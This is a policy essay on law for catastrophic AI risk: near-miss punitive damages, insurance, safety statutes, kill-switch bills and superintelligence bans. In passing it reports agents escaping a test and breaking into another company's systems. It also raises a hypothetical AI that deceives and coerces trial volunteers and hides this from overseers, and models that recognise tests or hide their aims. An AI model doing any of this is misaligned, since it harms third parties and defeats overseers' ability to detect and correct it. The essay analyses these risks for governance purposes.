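Weil proposes that courts collect for a catastrophe in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Defendants in those lawsuits would pay punitive damages on top of compensation. He offers this as an answer both to the problem of bankruptcy and to the more basic objection that extinction would leave no plaintiff or court.

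His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury concludes that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

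The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's loss and CT is the total expected loss that courts could compensate, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that total. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would have halved the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would have cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of the same measure across all the injuries that courts could compensate. The second fraction therefore directs more of the money to accidents closely related to the catastrophe.

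To see when a firm could pay, suppose the release in the earlier example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit. For the firm to face the full expected harm, the award must equal that harm divided by the chance of the near miss.

| Chance of killing one billion people | Expected harm | Award needed after a near miss | Can a $1 trillion firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
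| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $100 trillion | No |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion | Only by giving up everything |
| 1 in 100 million | $100 million | $100 billion | Yes |

With these figures, the remedy works fully only if a near miss is at least 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, the expected harm exceeds everything the firm owns, and no award could make the firm bear the full cost even if a near miss were certain. The remedy therefore suits a remote danger that tends to be preceded by minor accidents, and the more dangerous someone believes a release to be, the less they should rely on it. The survey estimates described earlier are well above 1 in 10,000, though they cover AI development as a whole and the risk from a single release could be far smaller.

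Near-miss damages would still strengthen the firm's incentive in the first row. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected cost of $1 billion, which is a hundred times what the firm faced without them, though only 1% of the expected harm. But the incentive would only loosely track the chance of catastrophe. Cutting that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would save the firm almost nothing, because the award would still exceed its wealth. Making near misses half as common would halve its expected bill, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this by increasing the award for each near miss when near misses are rarer, but this stops working once the firm cannot pay the larger award.

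Weil accepts part of this. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agreed that his scheme would not work well if developers expected near misses to be rare. He also points out that damages can deter without any accident if developers believe that a near miss is likely and that courts would punish it. But if a capable system would conceal its aims until it could succeed, developers would have little reason to expect a near miss.

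Existing law also limits punitive damages. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has held that the constitutional right to due process limits how far they may exceed compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change the first rule, and that a statute giving companies clear notice might ease the constitutional concern. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that accidents related to the catastrophe may be hard to identify, and that awards based on them would give developers unreliable information about what to fix. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, and that regulators must make similar estimates earlier, before any failure has provided evidence. His reply is fair against regulators who claim precision, but a regulator can order a specific precaution without calculating the chance of extinction.

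### Compulsory insurance

To influence developers who think the risk is close to zero, Weil would require insurance. Before using a powerful model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or its investors to put up the money. The required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers tend to be cautious because they pay when they underestimate a risk. Weil would apply the requirement to internal use as well as public release, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test.

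Insurance cannot replace liability, because a company that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a draft state report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause.

The larger problem is that a catastrophe could cause losses far beyond what insurers can cover. In 2024 Weil understood that policies topped out at around $10 billion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as feasible to cover. At $10 million a life, that is between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths. An insurer with a $20 billion limit loses the same amount whether 2,000 people die or a billion do. It has good reason to care how likely a serious accident is, but no financial reason to care how far the damage might exceed its limit. Its caution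 would still help with dangers that could cause both small and very large accidents, such as a badly sealed test environment.

Several proposals would make more money available for damages. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which frontier developers would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, much as American banks contribute to deposit insurance. This would increase the amount that could be paid, but all the developers together could not pay $10 quadrillion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would instead make the government the insurer of last resort and have it charge premiums based on risk. Developers would pay before anything went wrong, so the premiums could deter even a catastrophe after which nobody could claim. In that case, however, the premium is effectively a tax on estimated risk, and Weil objects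 that nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is before it fails.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends something similar for AI, with strict liability that falls on the developer alone and a cap that keeps the risk insurable. Weil replies that a cap may suit a system meant to compensate victims, but not one meant to prevent catastrophe. He says regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI. The paper points out that a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. A cap set near that level would weaken deterrence only a little, but one set at what insurers can cover would remove most of the deterrent for a trillion-dollar company.

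### Proof and secrecy

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove fault, but they still have to prove that a particular company's system caused their injury. Hugging Face, for example, could not identify the model that had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

Causation is harder still to prove when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download. A criminal who uses a model on the developer's servers may leave logs, but one who runs a downloaded copy may leave no evidence of which model he used. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a court might at least count that choice against them.

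For fault, he proposes a rule that stays within negligence law. If a model does something that would be a crime or a serious civil wrong had a person done it, the jury could infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful. The rule would help victims who cannot find an expert witness, since many qualified experts used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to models. It is a smaller change than strict liability and would deal with most of Weil's complaint about proof.

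Liability may also encourage secrecy. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that it knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) quotes Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia as saying that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear of punishment. Secrecy matters more for AI than for most products, because outsiders depend on developers to discover what their models can do. Near-miss damages could make the problem worse, since they would impose the largest penalties for the minor accidents that everyone else most needs to learn from.

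The usual reply is to make concealment more expensive than disclosure. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to look for a harm, report it, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired investigators could be personally liable. These penalties would help with accidents that are eventually discovered, but a company that expects an incident to stay hidden would still be tempted to say nothing. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to conceal, and concludes that independent experts or officials need the power to inspect developers before harm occurs.

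### Where courts and legislatures stand

American courts have begun to hear tort claims over AI models, mostly about what chatbots said to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a claim over harm to a teenager. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so it will not produce a final ruling. Other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over suicides and a killing that they say its chatbot encouraged. OpenAI responded to one of them that it had tested the model thoroughly. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers would raise different issues, and in July Weil saw no sign that Hugging Face wanted to sue.

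California has gone furthest in one respect, with a 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 316, that bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The victim must still prove negligence or some other ground for liability.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), introduced in February and sent to the House Judiciary committee, would let people injured by AI sue its developer. Weil says this bill and a similar one in New York rest on the principle that the developer pays, however careful it was, if its AI does something that would be a tort for a human and no user or intermediary intended it or was careless. In March 2025, a Rhode Island Senate committee recommended holding an earlier bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). That bill's House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), gave developers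 a defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

The AI-LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. The Senate bill announced in October 2026 would cover hacking by agents. Some opponents want states to stay out of the field. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove causation and obtain evidence from developers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, according to the website AI Standard of Care.

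The proposal aimed most directly at catastrophe is *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies, and those that published a model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. But strict liability would apply only once the harm reached one of these thresholds, so it would not cover the near misses on which Weil's proposal depends.

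## Can safety statutes prevent a catastrophe before it happens?

Damages deter a developer only if somebody survives to claim them and the developer can pay. A safety statute does not depend on either condition, because it can require precautions, fine a company that skips them or forbid a project before anyone gets hurt. But somebody still has to notice the danger in time, and the statutes passed so far leave most of that work to the developer.

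A developer might train a model, find nothing alarming in its usual tests, and deploy it even though it is dangerous. The tests may have missed the danger because the model recognised them as tests. A law that requires disclosure would do little about this. A law that requires an outside audit, or one that lets an official halt the system, might do more, but only under certain conditions.

### What enacted law requires

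The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The European Commission can run its own evaluation and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

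The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider a model's abilities and its tendencies, including whether it resists changes to its goals. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. They may go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within a limit set in advance, but each company sets its own limit and makes the first judgement about whether the model meets it.

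California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report before releasing a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and its list of causes includes a model evading its developer's control. The statute also protects employees who report such dangers.

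New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but allows less time to report an incident. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal bill would displace all three states' laws.

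| Law | Who must comply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who can order a stop | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No official | $1 million per violation |
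| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same companies as in California | 72 hours | No express power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The maximum Californian fine is about $1 million, which the same company takes in every 26 minutes. A fine that small will not change a decision worth billions. The state laws may have more effect through lawsuits, because an injured person could hold the company to the specific commitments in its published framework, which would make negligence easier to prove.

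### When the developer's tests miss the danger

Suppose SB 53 covers the developer whose tests were wrong. The company publishes its framework, runs the tests it describes and truthfully reports that it found nothing. It has broken no rule, and it needs nobody's permission to go ahead. Before something goes wrong, the statute makes a difference only if an outside researcher reads the report and spots a gap in the testing, or if an employee with doubts goes to the state, which she can do without losing her job.

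Even then, the law may not require a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone was harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the fourth could apply. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking but not escape, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The most serious known case of misaligned agents is therefore only arguably reportable under California's definition.

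The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to undergo audits by government-licensed organisations. The June 2026 draft behind it would have required an audit every six months and given auditors full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have checked whether the company was following its own safety plan. They would catch a company that had skipped a test or misreported a result, but would be less likely to catch a danger the plan had overlooked unless they also ran their own tests.

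The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some injury claims. If a certifier had missed the same danger as the developer, victims would have been worse off than with no audit. Certifiers that depend on developers for business would also have had a reason to be lenient.

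The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the United Kingdom by the British campaign group ControlAI, deals with the problem more directly. It would let government inspectors operate and test a model themselves, and order the company not to watch or record the tests or keep the detailed results. The developer then could not train its model to pass them, whether on purpose or by accident. This would help if the company's own tests had been too narrow or too familiar, but it would help less if the model can recognise when it is being tested, because it may recognise an inspector's test too.

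### The power to pull the plug

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use it in a "loss-of-control" scenario, starting with limits on what a model can do and ending with a full shutdown. Developers would also have to report serious failures.

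Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch, but would let the company decide whether to use it. In September, Kennedy tried to pass it quickly through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risk instead, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's example is a reason to define "advanced" carefully, but it does little to weaken the case for a switch on frontier models.

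In July, a federal kill switch would at first have been useless, because when Hugging Face discovered the break-in, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. An official would not have known which company to order to stop. The reporting duty might have helped more than the shutdown power if OpenAI had already noticed what its agents were doing. A shutdown order also cannot stop copies of a model that strangers have downloaded, or a system that has already moved itself elsewhere. The power is useful after somebody detects a problem and before the system is beyond the order's reach.

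The legal threshold for using such a power also matters. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the company's tests found nothing, the secretary may have no evidence of an imminent risk. ControlAI's draft sets a lower threshold. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction on a reasonable belief that certain dangerous capabilities in a model had reached, or were approaching, a level that put national security at material risk, even if the company had broken no rule. A direction would last up to six months, and to renew it the Home Secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons.

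A low threshold is also dangerous, because a minister could use the power against a company for other reasons. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* makes this argument about American governors, many of whom can suspend regulations and commandeer property once they declare an emergency. It notes that several states limited such powers only after the COVID-19 pandemic, when governors had already used them. It recommends that legislatures require objective, verifiable findings before an AI emergency can be declared, so a laboratory's warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny.

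That rule is sound for most emergencies, but in the case of the mistaken tests, a warning from inside the laboratory might be the only evidence. A compromise would let a warning justify a short halt while inspectors investigate, but require verified findings for a longer one. ControlAI's six-month limit is generous for a short halt of this kind.

### How to define what a ban forbids

A ban on dangerous systems does not require anyone to show that a particular model is misaligned, so it seems to avoid the problem of unreliable tests. But the legislature has to define a system that does not exist yet, precisely enough for a company to know whether it is breaking the law. Lawmakers have tried three kinds of definition.

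The most intuitive way for a statute to define the AI it bans is by comparison with people. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But computers have long beaten people at some tasks, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable. A summary that the sponsors published earlier that month was broader and included systems that only "match" human performance. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own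 account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This objection is strong against the word "match" and weaker against the bill's definition, though it gets stronger as models improve.

A legislature can instead define the forbidden system by the damage it could do. ControlAI's draft covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The Sanders–Casar bill has an alternative test of this kind, for AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Such a definition is based on the danger itself, so it excludes a brilliant but harmless chess program. But it is hard to prove that a system meets the definition, because nobody can safely demonstrate that it could defeat an army, and a prosecution after it had done so would come too late.

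Both bills therefore also rely on things officials can measure earlier. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Only this trigger, among these proposals, would certainly have caught the developer with the mistaken tests, because it depends on how much computing the company used, not on what the tests found. It would also catch a great many safe systems. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, which on its face would stop them from retraining a model to correct a newly discovered fault.

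ControlAI's draft monitors what it calls precursors to superintelligence:

- **Resources.** Major suppliers of AI computing power would have to keep a register of who uses it, how much they use and, if known, for what purpose.
- **Skills.** The draft lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
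- **Automated AI research.** Deliberately working towards AI systems that do AI research with "material autonomy" would be a crime.

It would also be a crime to work towards superintelligence on purpose, or with reckless disregard of the risk. A court would presume a substantial risk wherever the defendant's work had materially improved one of the listed skills. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For the $20 billion developer, that is $2 billion. The court would normally order the model destroyed. Because the crime lies in a human decision to develop the system, the law would avoid the gap over intention in hacking law.

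The list of skills makes the ban workable but also very broad. Suppose a security company trains an agent to break into its customers' systems to find and repair weaknesses. On a literal reading, the company is improving the ability to gain unauthorised access without human direction, which the draft treats as helping to develop superintelligence. The draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the campaign does not oppose AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and competitiveness. But hacking ability tends to grow with programming ability, and the draft would require precautions against skills that carry over in this way. How much ordinary AI development remained legal would depend on regulations that the Home Secretary has yet to write.

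The rule on automated research has the opposite weakness. An AI system acts with material autonomy only if no human specified or approved its objectives and methods before each important stage. A manager might take a project outside the ban by approving every stage without reading the plans. For the listed skills, the draft closes this loophole by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such wording for research.

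Despite these faults, the precursor approach seems the most promising of the three. A speed limit also forbids a lot of driving that would have hurt nobody, and drivers accept it because the rule is clear and a breach is easy to prove. The comparison supports narrow, measurable limits on computing power or particular skills more than it supports life sentences for improving a skill the government has not yet defined precisely.

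### Where the proposals stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The American ones lapse in early January, when a new Congress begins, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | Power to stop or forbid | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House in July |
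| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | With a House committee; sponsors are revising it for the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence; up to 20 years in prison | With committees in both chambers; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
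| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban on superintelligence; controls on precursors | Introduced in September without government support |
| ControlAI's American draft | Ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI development alone | ControlAI has shared it with congressional offices in both parties |

The British bill is ControlAI's work. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, and its definition of superintelligence matches the draft's, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, have asked the prime minister to support it. The government has refused and has also rejected a kill switch, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it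 is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Backbench bills rarely become law without government help. The bill could not punish work done wholly abroad, so it would also require ministers to seek an international ban.

The November elections improved the prospects of AI legislation in the United States, but passing it would still be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 56 Senate seats and 250 in the House. If they all voted for a bill, four Republican senators could get it past a filibuster. But President Trump, who has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", could veto it, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches might attract that many votes, but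 a ban almost certainly would not.

### Promises in place of statutes

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties for companies that break it.

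Companies can adopt voluntary commitments in weeks and revise them as the technology changes, and an auditor might find problems that a developer's own tests had missed. But the company could ignore the auditor's warnings or hire another auditor. The FRONTIER Act would add a government licence for the auditor and an official who could act on its findings. SB 53 takes a middle course by letting a company write its own safety promises and fining it for breaking them, though the company can change a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

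Companies' promises are also weakest under competitive pressure, which is when they matter most. A company that is ahead of its rivals can delay a release without falling behind, but one that fears losing ground has a reason to reinterpret what it promised. A statute removes some of that pressure because it also binds rivals in the same jurisdiction.

### States or Congress?

Since Congress has passed no comparable law, American rules for frontier AI have come from the states. Congress could override these rules with federal law, a power known as pre-emption. An attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in the Senate in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). LawAI, a research group, objected that the measure would have overridden an extremely broad category of state law and "replaced it with nothing".

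The legal scholar David Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, if not a moral duty, to protect their citizens' safety. In an earlier piece, which *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes, he argued that a decentralised system is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains influence over the officials meant to control it. A developer that won over a single national regulator would escape effective oversight everywhere, but if there were several regulators, it would have to win over each one. Kolt's advice to use several unrelated safeguards supports the same conclusion.

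Supporters of a single, light national rule worry about cost and competition with China. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country and that a confusing patchwork of laws would hurt the United States just as the race was beginning. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* also proposes federal pre-emption because states may overregulate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, said at a December panel that conflicting rules burden small businesses most.

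These complaints apply poorly to laws on catastrophic risk, though they are reasonable when made about the many other state AI bills. The California and New York statutes place their main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and they are so similar that one compliance team could handle both. Schruers took his example of conflicting rules from online age verification.

A better argument for national rules does not require them to be light. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, should act decisively because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A catastrophe would spread across state borders, and states cannot negotiate with China and have no intelligence agencies of their own. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, told the December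 panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Companies care who regulates them partly because it affects how strict the rules will be. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist calls the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while the company's president helps fund a political group that wants Congress to override the states.

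Trump has tried to curb state AI laws without an act of Congress. His December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says neither the president nor the FTC has that power. But pressure can lead a state to back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

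The FRONTIER Act brings the dispute to frontier safety. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Fiefia objected to a version that would have limited the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". In November, Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any rule that protected people more.

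A federal floor would suit existential risk better than a uniform rule. It would cover developers in states that have passed no law of their own, and it would let California or New York act if Congress underestimated the danger. But somebody would have to decide which state rules count as more protective. If Congress required audits twice a year, a state that required them quarterly would plainly qualify. A state that let developers skip the audits but banned them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk might be stricter or laxer than the federal law, depending on how its courts read "unreasonable".

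## Do constitutions and human rights law require governments to act, or stop them?

Legislatures deciding whether to pass a safety statute are bound by constitutions and human rights treaties, which can require a government to protect people from a danger and can also forbid it to use certain means. International and European law contain the strongest duties to protect life, but most frontier developers are in the United States, where the constitution mainly limits what the government may do.

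### Does the right to life already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They reason that precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. They also argue that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including those that private companies create.

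The best-known statement of precaution is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations (UN) conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments may not put off cost-effective precautions against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists are not yet certain. A year earlier, when climate science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador said that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". People who fear a misaligned superintelligence reason in the same way.

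This premise is well supported in environmental law, but it is more doubtful whether it extends to AI. Druzin and colleagues point out that treaties and courts have also applied precaution to chemicals, food and medicines, but the authorities they cite disagree about how widely it applies. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had recognised precaution as a principle of general international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take a precautionary approach, but it was considering greenhouse gases that pollute the sea.

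Lawyers also disagree about what precaution requires. On the mildest reading, it only permits regulation. A government that restricted AI imports could then defend itself in a trade dispute by citing a respected minority of scientists. On a second, stricter reading, states must act once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the same tribunal used in 2011 about seabed mining. On the strictest reading, developers would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI, because developers have most of the information, but they concede that it lacks international support. Their conclusion depends only on the second reading.

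Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has objected that precaution can forbid every option, because doing nothing is also risky. For example, a law that delays a medical AI system could lead to deaths, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has urged states to use AI to protect the right to life. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if regulators choose the cheapest effective measures. This is a good answer for laws aimed at the most capable systems, but it does not justify precaution against AI in general.

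### What states must foresee

The premise about the right to life has firmer support. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, protects that right. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the treaty and explains how it interprets the right in General Comment No. 36. The comment does not bind states, but it carries weight, and committee members meant it to codify their existing decisions, according to UN Geneva (2018).

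In that comment, the UN Human Rights Committee (2019) treats "foreseeable and preventable" deaths as deprivations of life even when an omission causes them. States must take reasonable care against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) explains that the duty also extends to people abroad if a state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

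Human rights treaties bind states, not the private companies that build AI systems, but a state must regulate dangerous private activities within its territory. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. It has also applied the duty to natural disasters, which suggests that a state could not excuse itself by saying that an AI system, rather than a person, caused the deaths.

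The hardest part of the argument is showing that extinction by AI is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase the Committee has not defined. Governments have at least acknowledged the possibility. In 2023 a White House research plan listed existential risk from advanced AI among long-term risks, and later that year 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and said that AI which escapes its testing environment is "too powerful", according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). President Trump rejects the idea of an AI takeover, but a threat can be foreseeable even if a government does not believe in it.

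Other parts of the law suggest a narrower duty to act. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". General Comment 36 expressly endorses precaution only in its passage on the environment. Minutes of the UN Human Rights Committee (2018) show that members reworked that passage during drafting.

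Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The outcome weakens their argument. The Committee found that Australia had violated the Torres Strait Islanders' rights to family life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. Rising seas are much better documented than misaligned superintelligence, so a right-to-life claim based on the risk of extinction from AI would be even harder to win.

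It is more convincing to make the narrower claim that any government with frontier developers in its territory has a duty to find out how serious the danger is and to supervise the activity. Governments have this duty because, after the Hugging Face incident, they can foresee that agents may escape and harm third parties. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), a case about mudslides, the European Court of Human Rights said that supervising dangerous activities includes setting rules on licensing, operation and security. Such rules would cover many of the precautions that also reduce extinction risk, and nobody would have to persuade a judge that extinction is likely.

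But the duty would leave governments a lot of freedom, because international courts let states choose how to protect life. Druzin and colleagues do not say what form AI regulation should take either. Their argument is therefore weaker against a government that has passed an inadequate law than against one that has done nothing. A state that required developers to publish their safety plans, for example, might satisfy a court even if its law did little to prevent a catastrophe.

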